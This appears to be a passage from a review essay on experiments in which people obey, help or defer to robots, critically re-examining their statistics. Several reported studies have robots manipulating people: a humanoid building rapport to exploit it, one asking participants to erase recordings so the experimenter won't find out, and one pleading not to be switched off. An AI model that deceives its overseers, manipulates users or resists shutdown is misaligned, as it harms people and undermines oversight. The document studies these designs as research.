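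Removing the sponsor entirely is harder, because a laboratory has to recruit people and get their consent. Field experiments can partly remove it. In *Would You Obey an Aggressive Robot*, Agrawal and Williams had a robot guard a building's exit and give instructions to people there. About 60% complied, although nobody had told them that the robot had any right to give orders. They might reasonably have assumed that whoever ran the building had put it there.

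Such a test would also need many more people than any of the obedience experiments had. Suppose that researchers compare a robot with a person, each with and without a visible sponsor, to see whether the robot loses more obedience than the person when the sponsor disappears. With *n* people in each of the four groups and obedience near 50%, the standard error of that comparison is

√(4 × 0.5 × 0.5 / *n*) = 1/√*n*.

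An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points if that difference is about 2.8 standard errors. This requires 196 people in each of four groups, or 784 in total. The first Manitoba experiment had 27 people and the Polish shock experiment had 40.

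## Whether a position of authority makes a robot more persuasive

Every robot in the Milgram-type experiments had the experimenter's position, so those experiments can't show how much the position contributed to obedience. Saunderson and Nejat (2021) varied the robot's position in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*. Their robot changed people's minds less often when it was in charge than when it was there to help.

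### Pepper as researcher and as helper

The experiment separated two kinds of authority. Formal authority comes from a role, such as boss, teacher or parent, and is similar to the authority from position described in earlier sections. "Real" authority, in Saunderson and Nejat's terms, comes from controlling things people want, such as money.

Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* describes how the researchers randomly split 32 people aged 18 to 41 into two equal groups. In one group, the humanoid robot Pepper ran the study. It stood alone in the room, called each person in and told them where to sit, while Saunderson watched by camera. Most people in this group looked uncomfortable for up to two minutes. In the other group, Saunderson ran the session and introduced Pepper as a helper.

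The tasks tested attention and memory. Hopkin's *To Better Persuade a Human, a Robot Should Use This Trick* describes one in which people listened to a string of directions (up, left, left, down) and worked out where on a grid they had ended up. They gave a first answer, Pepper suggested another, and they gave a final answer. Saunderson and Nejat measured persuasion by how much the suggestion changed the answer. Everyone did three tasks twice, in one round with Pepper offering money for correct answers and in the other with Pepper taking money away for wrong ones.

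As a helper, Pepper was about 60% persuasive with both men and women. When it was in charge, it persuaded about 45% of the women and 25% of the men. It was also more persuasive when it offered rewards than when it threatened penalties.

According to Cosmos, Pepper's suggestions were always right, so people who resisted the robot in charge were rejecting good advice, which is disuse rather than overtrust. The experiment didn't test bad advice, but if the helper role makes any suggestion easier to accept, more people would also make commission errors when the robot is in that role.

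The evidence for a difference between men and women is weak because only 16 people met the robot in charge. If the sexes were evenly split, the figures of 25% and 45% are each based on about eight people. Saunderson pointed to a review of 70 studies in which men tended to be more defiant toward authority, but called the idea that Pepper threatened the men "a bit speculative."

A bigger problem is that the two conditions differed in more than Pepper's role. The helper worked beside a human scientist, who turned to it after each guess and asked what it thought. Nobody visibly vouched for the robot in charge, so it may have scored lower because it lacked a human partner rather than because it had a higher rank. Saunderson and Nejat could have separated these explanations by leaving people alone with a Pepper that called itself a helper. They also did not test a person in Pepper's role, so the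 contrast with human authority, which usually makes people more persuasive, rests on earlier research.

Pepper still had some influence when it was in charge. Everyone finished the study, and most people in that condition changed at least some answers. They accepted Pepper's authority to tell them to sit down and start the next task, but doubted its count of police stations on a map. That is reasonable, because running a study doesn't give anyone a better memory. This explains why authority didn't make Pepper more persuasive, but the drop in its persuasiveness remains unexplained.

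Saunderson and Nejat explain the advantage of rewards with prospect theory, in which people play safe when they stand to gain and gamble when they stand to lose. If Pepper's suggestion felt safer than one's own guess, people would take it to win money and reject it when trying to avoid a loss. This needs an extra assumption. Suppose that an answer is right with probability *p*, that the prize or fine is *r*, and that *v* is the value a person puts on a gain or loss. The answer is then worth

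*p* × *v*(*r*) with a reward, and (1 − *p*) × *v*(−*r*) with a penalty.

Both increase with *p*, since *v*(−*r*) is negative, so the better choice is always the answer more likely to be right, however much the person likes or dislikes gambling. Prospect theory can explain the difference only if near misses also affected the payment, or if people felt surer of Pepper's reliability than of their own. People may simply dislike a robot that threatens to take their money. The University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures* describes the reward round first. If everyone did the rounds in that order, some may have been tired of Pepper's advice by the second.

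### Coaches and punishers

Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, gave humans and robots the same position, that of a coach. Participants searched grainy radar images for hostile vehicles and practiced until they felt ready for a test. After every 25 images, the screen displayed a made-up score just above the pass mark. The first four times a participant tried to move on to the test, the coach urged more practice, and the last time it called this "absolutely essential." The researchers measured how long people carried on between their first and fifth attempts to move on. (There was no test.)

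In the first study, 60 civilians carried on for an average of 21.5 minutes with a human coach, 9.6 minutes with the small humanoid Nao and 9.8 minutes with a modified Roomba, a disc-shaped vacuum cleaner with a camera on top. The Roomba scored 0.37 out of 100 for human-likeness and Nao about 46, yet compliance was nearly the same. People carried on longer with a coach in the room than with one on a video screen (15.6 minutes against 11.7), but the difference was significant only after the researchers adjusted for how long each person had practiced beforehand (*p* = 0.054 before adjustment). With only ten people in each combination of coach and setting, the study could have missed a moderate effect of either embodiment or human-likeness.

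The second study used 91 cadets at the US Air Force Academy, whom Haring and colleagues expected to be more obedient. The cadets continued for 27.6 minutes with a human coach but only about nine with a robot. Baxter, a humanoid about six feet tall, did no better than the small robots. The human coach was a fourth-year cadet and most of the participant pool were first-years, so she, unlike the robots, outranked most of them. The cadets' habit of following orders evidently didn't carry over to a robot that an experimenter had introduced as their coach.

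All the coaches had the same position, so these studies don't show whether having one makes a robot more or less persuasive. They do show that a robot in that position was much less persuasive than a person in it. Haring and colleagues suggest that participants may not have accepted the authority the experimenter gave the robots. Several participants complained afterwards that the coaches' feedback wasn't much help, which would also undermine a robot's perceived expertise. Participants still searched the images about as accurately for a robot as for a person, whereas people in the Polish file-renaming study renamed far fewer files under Pepper. As in that study, no group worked without a supervisor, so it's unclear how much of the nine or ten minutes was due to the robot.

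In principle, a robot that can punish people has a stronger claim to be in charge. In *What Happens When Robots Punish?* (2021), Jois and Wagner had 40 people sort colored chips while wearing an exoskeleton, a wooden frame strapped to their shoulders and arms, with motors that could lock its joints. Anyone who made a mistake or sorted too slowly was ordered to stop for ten seconds. In one of the two rounds, the frame also locked their arms. For half of the participants, the robot decided when to punish, and for the other half, the experimenter pressed a button. Participants could try to keep sorting despite the order, and a $3 bonus for sorting 40 chips in two minutes gave them a reason to.

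People respected every punishment in 30 of 40 rounds when the experimenter was the punisher, compared with 21 of 40 when the robot was. Jois and Wagner suggest that people may not grant a robot the social authority to punish. Their test gives *p* = 0.036, but it treats the 80 rounds as independent, although each person played two. If everyone behaved the same way in both rounds, there would be only 40 independent observations, and *p* would be about 0.14.

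There is also a more mundane explanation. People under the robot made about two more mistakes per round, so they received more punishments and had more chances to ignore one. As an illustration, suppose that everyone ignores any single punishment with probability 0.13, whoever gives it, and that people receive two per round from the experimenter and four from the robot. The chances of respecting them all are

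0.87² ≈ 76% and 0.87⁴ ≈ 57%,

which is most of the gap that Jois and Wagner found. The extra mistakes would still need explaining. People may have concentrated less for a robot, but the researchers counted mistakes by counting punishments, so an experimenter who was slow with the button would also have produced a lower count. Jois and Wagner call the study exploratory, and hadn't planned to analyze compliance at all.

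### Authority from manner and size

A robot in a street or shop usually has nobody to introduce it as being in charge. In *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots* (2025), Chang, Rea and colleagues tried to make a robot seem authoritative through its behavior alone. They interviewed 11 researchers about hiding the human operator in Wizard of Oz experiments. These researchers script the robot's conversation, time its replies evenly, keep its movements regular, and don't let it react to things it couldn't have seen. Chang and colleagues reversed these practices, hoping that the robot would seem unusually capable or seem to be controlled by a person.

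In one study, people in Taiwan watched videos of the robot Pepper working as a museum guide and imagined being the visitor. In one version, Pepper chatted freely, paused for between half a second and five seconds, moved unevenly, and commented on what the visitor was doing behind it. In the other, it gave clipped answers and moved in straight lines. Pepper then made four requests: to fill in a questionnaire, walk with it to its charger, donate 1,000 yen to robot research, and listen to an advertisement.

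The 942 people in the final analysis agreed to an average of 3.53 requests from the chatty robot and 3.42 from the clipped one (*p* = 0.047). But they rated the chatty robot lower on authority (3.87 compared with 4.09), and did not think it was more capable or more likely to have a human operator. The small increase in compliance apparently did not come about in either of the ways Chang and colleagues had planned.

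The extra compliance amounts to about one more "yes" for every nine people. More than half of it came from the advertisement, which 99% agreed to hear from the chatty robot and 92% from the clipped one. (The counts for each request imply slightly higher averages than the paper reports, 3.66 and 3.54, but nearly the same gap.) People may well be readier to listen to a robot that has been good company. Chang and colleagues consider this possibility, but they favor the explanation that the question about authority measured the museum's authority instead of the robot's. People were asked how much they felt "the presence of an authority in the room," so they could easily have been thinking of the museum.

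Chang and colleagues also estimated how much of the effect passed through rated authority. The chatty manner lowered the rating by 0.21 points, and each extra point went with 0.10 more requests accepted. Apart from that, the chatty manner added 0.13 requests. Together these give

0.13 − 0.21 × 0.10 ≈ 0.11,

the total difference between the versions. On this estimate, authority still helps a robot, but something else about the chatty robot helped more. The link between authority and compliance is only a correlation, however, and people rated the robot's authority after answering its requests. Someone who had just said yes four times might have reported more authority to make sense of it. Saying yes also cost nothing except watching a 30-second video of an actor doing the task, and some people said they agreed out of curiosity.

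Height is a simpler sign of authority, since people tend to see tall people as more dominant and persuasive. In *A Matter of Height*, Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025) tested this effect with a wheeled service table built to either 95 or 132 centimeters. They told 44 students that an experiment was over and left them waiting for their course credit. The table then rolled in with a tablet that asked for volunteers to answer 300 questions and let them stop after every 25.

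Students answered an average of 132.9 questions for the short table and 80.6 for the tall one. The paper reports this difference as significant at *p* = 0.05, but its test statistic, *F*(1, 40) = 4.00, gives about 0.052, so the result is borderline and comes from a small sample. The students rated the two tables as about equally competent but felt more discomfort with the tall one. When explaining why they had helped, they mostly said they wanted to be useful or were curious, and they didn't mention height.

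The table held no position of authority and asked for a favor rather than giving an order, so this experiment is only loosely connected to authority. But this result and Baxter's suggest that making a robot bigger does not reliably increase compliance. However, Faber and colleagues cite a 2013 study of telepresence robots, which let a distant person talk through a screen on wheels. Operators had less authority when the robot was shorter than the person they were talking to, so height may help when people see a human on the other end.

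### Pressure from a group of robots

Peers can put pressure on someone without having any authority over them. Psychologists usually study this with Solomon Asch's method from the 1950s, in which several accomplices give the same obviously wrong answer about the length of some lines before the real participant answers. People may agree with the group because the others might know better (informational conformity) or to avoid standing out (normative conformity).

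In a 2018 study titled *Children conform, adults resist*, Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues tested whether people would conform to a group of robots. According to *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), children went along with the robots while adults tended to resist. The same paper also describes an experiment by Brandstetter and colleagues that found no significant conformity to robots, and one by Salomons and colleagues in which people did conform. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025) cites another study, titled *Adults still can't resist*, on normative conformity to a social robot. So it isn't settled that adults are immune to social pressure from robots.

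For adults at least, the difficulty of the question may matter. Someone who can see which line is longer doesn't need a robot's opinion, so only the wish to fit in could make them agree. Saunderson and Nejat made their tasks hard enough that people would want help. The robot's success as a helper was therefore probably closer to informational conformity than to peer pressure, and calling it a peer removed a reason to resist. Children may feel more need to fit in with robots, or may assume that the robots know something. If so, adults' resistance to Pepper as an authority figure isn't evidence that children would resist it too.

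### What could reconcile the results

Some experiments did find that authority makes a robot more persuasive. McClurg (2025), in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, calls the evidence mixed and cites two such experiments. In one, by Sembroski and colleagues, people were more likely to comply with a robot they saw as having more authority than the experimenter. In the other, by Hou and colleagues, people worked in a team with a human and a robot, and whichever of the two had authority influenced them more. This directly contradicts the Toronto result, unless the two robots had different kinds of authority.

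It may have differed in legitimacy, which is Saunderson's preferred explanation. On this view, people accept an authority when they share its goals and trust it to achieve them, and most participants had probably never met a social robot. Pepper also welcomed people to "my study," as if it were the scientist. People can more easily believe that a robot is passing on a researcher's instructions, as the file-renaming robots in Manitoba seemed to be, than that it has its own research project. Some museum visitors similarly wrote that Pepper had authority because it represented the museum. None of these experiments tested legitimacy directly by keeping the robot and its role the same and giving it a believable appointment for only some participants.

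Another explanation is that a robot in charge threatens people's sense of autonomy, so they refuse its advice to assert themselves. The weaker effect on men in Toronto and the discomfort with the tall table support this only indirectly. Jois and Wagner offer some evidence against it. People whose arms a robot could lock did not report feeling significantly less calm or safe than those whose arms a person could lock, though with 20 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference. Jois and Wagner also describe a field test in which a robot approached people who were using their phones while walking and asked them to stop. More people complied when it cut toward them like a security guard than when it approached in a friendly way. This suggests that dominance doesn't always backfire, though it may have worked here because most people already agree that they shouldn't stare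 at a phone while walking.

Some of the disagreement could also arise because what people say about authority differs from what they do. Only Chang and colleagues tested this among the studies here, and they found that people complied slightly more with the lower-rated robot. A researcher using only the questionnaire would have concluded that the chatty manner had failed.

The stakes were low in all of these experiments. People in Toronto started with $10, the chip sorters were playing for $3, and the cadets risked some boredom. None of the experiments varied the stakes and the robot's position together, so they provide little evidence about the Georgia Tech team's guess that their robot became an "authority figure" in the smoke. The people in Toronto had also committed to an answer before Pepper spoke, so switching meant admitting that the robot was right. Someone who opens a door onto a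 smoky corridor has no earlier answer to defend and may be glad that anything is in charge.

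## Robots that make odd or risky requests

In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) tested whether people would do a potentially harmful favor for a robot with no authority over them. The robot asked passers-by to let it into a locked student dormitory at Harvard.

### The robot at the dormitory door

The robot was a TurtleBot, a small wheeled machine without a face or arms. A hidden operator drove it and chose what it said. On evenings in March 2016, it waited outside a door that opened only with a swipe card. When people came near, a synthesized voice said, "Hello! Would you let me in?" The robot couldn't get through unless someone held the door or pressed the wheelchair button.

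The students had good reasons to refuse. Signs at every entrance discouraged them from letting others follow them in, and less than a week earlier, an email had warned them about thieves who got in that way. The robot also had a camera. In some encounters it carried a box of cookies, and in others it stood inside and asked to be let out. Altogether, 108 people took part in 72 encounters, either alone or in groups of two to five. The numbers who helped were:

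| Request | People alone | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot asks to enter | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Robot with cookies asks to enter | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Plain robot asks to leave | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |

Letting a robot out of a building doesn't give it access to anything, so if worries about security were the main reason people kept the robot out, most people should have let it leave. Only 4 of 10 did. The difference between that 40% and the 19% who let the robot in was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.18), but the samples were too small to support Booth and colleagues' conclusion that people were as likely to help in one direction as in the other. Many people told the researchers that they hadn't known what the robot was for, and some saw no harm in leaving it alone, so many of the refusals may have had little to do with caution.

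### What the cookies added

For the delivery version, the researchers invented a start-up called Robot Grub, gave it a website, and put its name on a transparent box on top of the robot. The box held cookies from a late-night delivery company that the students knew. The robot said, "I am making a delivery." Almost everyone interviewed thought the robot was delivering cookies, and nobody in this version gave uncertainty about the robot's purpose as a reason for their decision.

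The box made it look as if the robot was on an errand for a company and somebody upstairs was waiting for it. This is borrowed legitimacy, the assumption that someone responsible sent the robot. Even if that is true, it doesn't mean the robot may come in, since a human courier without a card has no right to enter a locked dormitory either. According to Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, only one person considered whether the robot was authorized. That was probably the student who asked it, "Do you have swipe?" The robot repeated its request, and the student's group let it in.

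The researchers changed the robot's appearance and its words together, so the experiment can't show which mattered. A plain robot that claimed to be making a delivery might have done just as well. People may also have been kinder to a robot with cookies because they like cookies.

### Why groups let it in

The disguise made little difference to groups, which usually let the plain robot in as well. Booth and colleagues suggest that people in groups felt reassured by each other's presence and kept their doubts to themselves.

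Part of the explanation may be simpler, since it takes only one person to hold a door. Suppose that each member of a group would do so with probability 0.19, the rate for people alone. A pair would then let the robot in with probability

1 − 0.81² ≈ 34%.

If each person independently had a 19% chance of letting the robot in, a group would need about six people to reach 71%. Nineteen of the 25 groups were pairs, so having more people who might agree doesn't seem to be enough to explain the result. However, the 19% comes from only 16 people. If the true rate were 40%, pairs would let the robot in 64% of the time, which would leave little to explain.

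Groups also seemed to be having more fun. People alone typically walked past warily or patiently held the door, while groups often laughed and talked about how weird or cool the robot was. One woman admitted she had helped the cookie robot only to share the video on Snapchat. A member of one group that let the robot in also kicked it. People enjoying themselves don't need to know what a robot is for, which would explain why the cookies hardly mattered to groups.

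### The people who mentioned a bomb

In 15 of the 72 encounters, someone said, at the door or in the interview afterwards, that the robot might be a bomb. In 13 of those 15, people helped it through the door anyway (7 of 8 people alone and 6 of 7 groups). Where nobody mentioned a bomb, people helped in 29 of 57 encounters, or 51%. Booth and colleagues say the participants did not seem to be joking, and suggest that people assumed someone else would deal with the danger, especially in a dormitory with its own staff and security guards.

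The figure of 13 in 15 doesn't show that fear of a bomb made people more helpful, because the difference from the other encounters was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.078). The interviews may also have produced part of the difference. According to the paper's description of its measures, researchers asked people who had helped what concerns they had, and people who had refused why they refused. The first question could prompt someone to think of a danger they hadn't considered at the door. In 18 encounters, people declined the interview. The 15 also come from all versions of the experiment, including the one in which the robot was trying to leave.

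Booth and colleagues count every successful entry as overtrust. But overtrust means underestimating a risk, and a student who mentioned a bomb had at least thought of that risk. Harvard had received several bomb threats in the previous four years, including two that proved unfounded, so a student could easily mention a bomb while thinking one extremely unlikely. A student who thought a bomb was likely and still opened the door must have had some motive other than trust.

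The experiment also had no human visitor for comparison. Booth and colleagues cite a government report on undercover agents who tried to follow airport employees into restricted areas in 1999 and succeeded in 71 of 75 attempts. The settings are too different for a direct comparison, but people evidently hold secure doors for other people too. The plain robot succeeded with 19% of people who were on their own, and a student carrying books might have succeeded much more often.

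### A faulty robot in a friend's house

People at Harvard knew almost nothing about the robot they met, but in an experiment at the University of Hertfordshire, some people had just seen their robot make mistakes. Forty people came one at a time to a real house, supposedly to have lunch with a friend (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots*). The friend was out, but the friend's robot was there. It worked properly for some visitors, while for others it carried out the wrong command and sometimes drove in the wrong direction.

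The robot then made four odd requests. It asked the visitor to throw away a pile of the friend's unopened letters and to pour orange juice into a plant. It invited them to look up a recipe on the friend's laptop and gave them the password to the friend's account.

The visitors rated the faulty robot as less trustworthy but were about as willing to do what it asked. University of Hertfordshire's *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future* reports that 89.4% of participants followed the robot's instructions. That figure matches 143 of 160 requests, four for each of the 40 participants. It can't be a share of the participants themselves, because 35 of 40 would be 87.5% and 36 would be 90%. If the researchers calculated it from requests, participants refused 17 of them, and between 23 and 35 people did everything the robot asked.

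The type of request affected people's willingness to comply more than the robot's faults did. The companion paper, *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015), reports that willingness depended significantly on the nature of the task, such as whether its effects could be undone. So the visitors gave the requests at least some thought. But with such high compliance and only 40 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the faults.

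Salem and colleagues also asked the visitors to explain their decisions. Twenty-six of the 40 (65%) wrote they had simply followed instructions, which the researchers call "autopilot mode." Eight (20%) mentioned that it was an experiment or said they wouldn't normally act this way, and six (15%) expressed regret. More may have complied because it was an experiment, since nobody asked about that directly. Some saw the robot as an extension of the researcher or programmer, and a few brought up Milgram themselves.

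"Autopilot" describes how people acted but not why. A visitor could also have had sensible reasons for complying. The robot belonged to the friend, who might well have told it that the letters were junk. A robot that has its owner's password also seems to have permission to use it. Driving in the wrong direction would make the robot look less competent, but a visitor could still have believed that it had the owner's trust and was acting on the owner's behalf.

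### In the room or on a screen

Booth and colleagues also cite Bainbridge and colleagues, who found that people trusted a robot more when it was physically present. In the fuller version of the experiment, published in 2011, people moved books for a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on a live video feed. They greeted it and readily cooperated with it in both cases, but were more likely to follow its strangest request, to throw books away, when it was in the room.

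The robot, the request and the university were the same in both conditions, so the difference is hard to explain by how competent the robot seemed or by any legitimacy it borrowed from the university. Unclear gestures on the screen don't seem to explain it either, because the result was the same when the researchers added information to the video about where the robot was pointing. People also kept a greater distance from the robot when it was in the room, as they might with a stranger. This suggests that refusing it in person felt ruder, although its presence might also have made the request seem more serious.

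Later reviews disagree about how much physical presence matters. *The benefit of being physically present*, a survey of 33 experiments, found that robots were more persuasive in the room than on a screen. Esterwood, Guan and colleagues (2025) pooled 34 studies and found no significant difference in how human-like robots seemed, how socially present they felt or how much they engaged people. But these are impressions, and people can have the same impression of two robots yet find it harder to refuse the one beside them. *Do robots need bodies?* (Hindi, 2026) quotes Lionel Robert, a coauthor of the 2025 analysis, who said that presence may not matter for persuasion but "we really do not know yet."

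### Winning trust in order to use it

The Harvard and Hertfordshire robots made their requests after little or no acquaintance, whereas con artists often take longer. *Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction* (Aroyo, Rea and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment based on the methods of Kevin Mitnick, a hacker known for social engineering, or talking people into giving him information. The child-sized humanoid iCub first asked participants a series of private questions, then gave them reliable clues in a treasure hunt, and finally urged them to gamble the money they had won.

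Participants tended to disclose sensitive information, follow the robot's suggestions and gamble. Aroyo and colleagues interpret this as the robot building trust and rapport and then exploiting them. The treasure hunt is the best evidence for that, since participants had seen that the clues worked. The gamble is harder to interpret because people also gamble for fun, and more readily with money they have just won. Anyone who gambled because the clues had worked trusted the robot too much, since knowing where treasure is hidden doesn't mean it can predict a bet. Participants may have answered personal questions just to be polite.

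In their review of overtrust, Aroyo and colleagues mention another experiment, in which a very human-like robot got people to break rules. The robot was a copy of the Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro, and participants, who believed they were evaluating a robot teacher, first learned about the real professor's achievements. After a few lessons, the robot asked them to take a forbidden photograph. It then asked them to go behind a curtain, which the experimenter had forbidden, and erase the session's recordings from a computer so that the experimenter wouldn't find out. It also asked them to shred confidential papers, supposedly about an earlier participant who hadn't helped it. The compliance score gave less credit when the robot had to repeat a request. The 16 participants averaged 75% for the requests that the group as a whole considered inappropriate, compared with 90% for the others.

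Here the robot was working against the person who had apparently put it in charge, so participants who obeyed it weren't simply obeying the experimenter. They may have been deferring to the professor whose face it had, or suspected that everything, including the curtain, was part of the test. A second group with an ordinary-looking robot would have helped separate the professor's influence from the robot's.

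### Telling the motives apart

People may hold a door for a robot because they trust it, don't want to be rude, are curious about what it will do next, or find the situation funny. They may also assume that whoever sent the robot had the right to send it. Only some of these experiments can distinguish between these motives, mostly because they changed something that should affect one motive more than the others.

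At Hertfordshire, people rated the robot's competence as less trustworthy when it malfunctioned but complied about as often, so trust in its competence probably wasn't the main reason they complied. In the Harvard interviews, people who reported more trust in autonomous systems were more likely to have helped (a correlation of 0.38), which seems to suggest that trust did matter. But they gave those ratings after the encounter, so having helped may have raised them.

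Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024), in *More Than Trust*, address this problem by asking people why they would comply without mentioning trust. They point out that the 2016 evacuation researchers had asked participants whether following the robot meant that they trusted it, which may have prompted them to say yes. In one of their studies, 50 people read about three situations. An unfamiliar robot told them to follow it during a fire alarm, asked for their identification, or asked them to unplug another robot's internet cable. They also said whether they would comply if a specialist, such as a fire marshal or security guard, had deployed the robot:

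| Request | No sender named | Sent by a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the robot in a fire | 94% | 96% |
| Hand over identification | 26% | 38% |
| Unplug the cable | 32% | 44% |

Naming a responsible sender therefore persuaded six more of the 50 people in each of the two less urgent situations. This is the most direct evidence here for borrowed legitimacy, but the effect is modest. The same people answered both questions, so some may have guessed that the added detail was supposed to change their minds. The detail made others more suspicious, and one pointed out that "the robot could be lying." In the fire, many said they would follow the robot because they didn't know where else to go, which isn't the same as trusting it.

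In a video study by Weerawardhana and colleagues, 46 people watched robots make the same requests. Some viewers made the requests seem legitimate by inventing a job for the robot, such as checking whether visitors were supposed to be in the building. Weerawardhana and colleagues suspect they did this to justify a decision they had already made or wanted to make. If so, some of the borrowed legitimacy that people report is an excuse for complying rather than a reason. All of these answers are also predictions, and people may be wrong about what they would do, as Salem was in expecting common sense to prevail in the friend's house.

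A stricter test has the robot contradict the person it seems to work for. In an experiment with 106 participants, the experimenter told people to switch a robot off when they had finished working with it, and the robot then asked them not to. Most people switched it off, as we would expect if the robot's authority came from the experimenter. The one third who left it on must have had another motive. People with a positive attitude toward robots were more likely to leave it on, which could reflect sympathy or curiosity as easily as trust.

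Whether people think a human is operating the robot doesn't seem to matter much. In the Harvard study, those who suspected an operator were more likely to talk to the robot (61% compared with 33%), but they were not significantly more or less likely to help it. In a later experiment with the robot Pepper, Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues found that perceived autonomy changed how sincere people thought the robot was (*Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*).

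None of these experiments isolates the effect of curiosity or amusement. Both should fade as people get used to robots, so one test would be to send the same robot to the same door for several months. Booth and colleagues instead had to exclude anyone who had already heard about it. The robot would get in less often over time if people helped mainly because it was new, but it might get in more often if they helped because they assumed that someone had sent it.

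### Doors that robots use every day

That second possibility is a problem for buildings that delivery robots visit routinely. When nearly every robot at the door is delivering food, a resident who assumes one is harmless and lets it in is almost always right. An attacker can exploit this by copying a delivery robot's box and logo. Residents can't tell the difference by looking, so better-calibrated trust in delivery robots wouldn't help much.

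A robot can also wait. If each person who comes by alone lets it in with probability 0.19, and they decide independently, its chance of getting in after *n* people is

1 − 0.81^*n*,

which is 57% after four people and 88% after ten. With the cookie robot's rate of 76%, it is already 94% after two. So even a door where most people refuse isn't secure against a patient robot, unless someone reports it. One Harvard student did run to fetch the security guard, but the guard knew about the study and let them both in.

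People do expect patrol robots to ask questions, so a fake one could collect names and identification without entering a building. In the video study, 25% of viewers said they would hand their identification to a semi-humanoid robot and 38% said they would hand it to a small TurtleBot, although neither robot had explained the request.

Booth and colleagues raise the possibility of a standard system for authorizing robots to enter secure buildings. A robot could identify itself to the door electronically, and residents could refuse any robot that asked them to let it in. This would take the decision away from passers-by, who are poorly placed to make it. The system wouldn't stop someone from hijacking an authorized robot, which researchers have shown is possible with household and surgical robots. The building would also need a way to cancel a robot's access as soon as its owner lost control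 of it.

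## Robot advice on whether to kill

The 2024 experiments by Holbrook and colleagues simulated lethal decisions, with higher stakes than letting a delivery robot into a dormitory, where a student can reasonably expect that nobody will get hurt. The researchers showed participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and asked them to treat the simulation as if real lives depended on it. A robot then advised the participants, but its opinions were random.

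### Twelve targets and a guessing robot

Each participant controlled a simulated armed drone that visited 12 destinations. At each one, eight gray aerial photographs of buildings flashed by for 650 milliseconds each. Four were marked with a check mark for enemy fighters and four with a tilde for civilians. One of the eight then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which it had been.

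The participant chose a label, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and learned whether the robot agreed. They then chose a label and rated their confidence again before either firing a missile or withdrawing. The researchers explained that surviving enemies would also kill civilians, so never firing would not keep civilians safe.

The robot introduced itself as programmed to process such images but fallible, and told participants that the decisions were theirs. It couldn't actually process the images. It agreed with participants in half the trials and disagreed in the rest, regardless of the correct answer, and they never found out whether their answers had been right.

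The researchers ran the experiment first with 135 undergraduates in a laboratory and then with 423 American adults online:

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First label correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Label reversed after the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Label reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final label correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decision to fire or withdraw went against the first label after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

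UC Merced's press release *Study* (2024) describes this as about two thirds of people changing their minds. But the percentages are of decisions, so some participants may have given in every time and others hardly ever.

### Why the advice had to be random

With a competent adviser, many reversals would be sensible corrections, and it would be hard to tell them from blind deference. Random advice removes that problem. Suppose that a participant's first label is right with probability *a*. There are only two labels, and the robot's disagreement is no clue to the truth, so when it disagrees it is right with probability 1 − *a*. If the participant then reverses with probability *s*, whether or not the first label was right, the final accuracy is

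*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*s*.

This gives 46% for the laboratory figures. The students actually ended at 53.8%, so they were somewhat selective. If their first labels were as accurate in these trials as overall, they gave up about 53% of their correct labels and 72% of their wrong ones.

The online figures are harder to reconcile. The same formula predicts accuracy of 45%, but accuracy fell to 41.3%, which suggests people gave up correct labels more readily than wrong ones. Holbrook and colleagues report the opposite, based on their statistical model. Both can be true only if people's first labels happened to be unusually accurate in the trials where the robot disagreed.

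Holbrook and colleagues argue that people might have noticed that a robot which disagreed half the time was faulty. That would have been difficult. Two observers who are independently right with probabilities *a* and *r* disagree with probability

*a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*r*,

which equals one half only if one of them is guessing. But a robot that was right 90% of the time would still disagree with a typical student about a third of the time, and would do so in six or more of 12 trials about once in every six sessions. Even a participant who suspected that somebody was guessing had good reason to suspect themselves. In the laboratory, the first labels that people later reversed after a disagreement had an average confidence of 49, compared with 66 for the ones they kept.

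So people deferred mostly when they had little evidence of their own. This is overtrust, since the robot had no information, but the evidence against its advice was a fading memory of a picture, which is much weaker than an exit sign in plain view. The participants' main mistake was to believe the robot when it told them it could see the images.

The effect on confidence is more worrying. When the robot agreed, people who kept their labels became about 16 points more confident, although its agreement was random and so was no evidence that they were right. When it disagreed, those who kept their labels became about 9 points less confident. Among those who changed their labels, confidence stayed at about 48 in the laboratory and rose from 50 to 54 online, so most of them still weren't sure that the robot was right.

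Participants were less willing to reverse a civilian label than an enemy one. Holbrook and colleagues see this as a sign that participants took the task seriously, and suggest that bad advice to hold fire may be more persuasive than bad advice to kill.

### Competence mattered more than a body

Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. The more capable they thought the robot was relative to themselves, the more they reversed their decisions. This fits the idea that people defer to a robot because they see it as an expert. In the same laboratory's simulations of a fire and a shooting, however, liking the robot predicted deference better than its perceived ability did. The online participants rated ability after the task, so giving in to the robot may have raised their ratings of it. The study also had no human adviser for comparison.

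In the laboratory, 66 students worked with RoboThespian, a humanoid 1.75 meters tall, and 69 worked with a life-sized projection of it. Physical presence made no significant difference, but the estimate is imprecise. The 95% interval for the factor by which presence changed the effect of disagreement on the odds runs from about 0.25 to more than 3. The result is also consistent with the finding that people were more likely to throw away books for a robot in the room, since choosing a different label from an adviser's is hardly rude.

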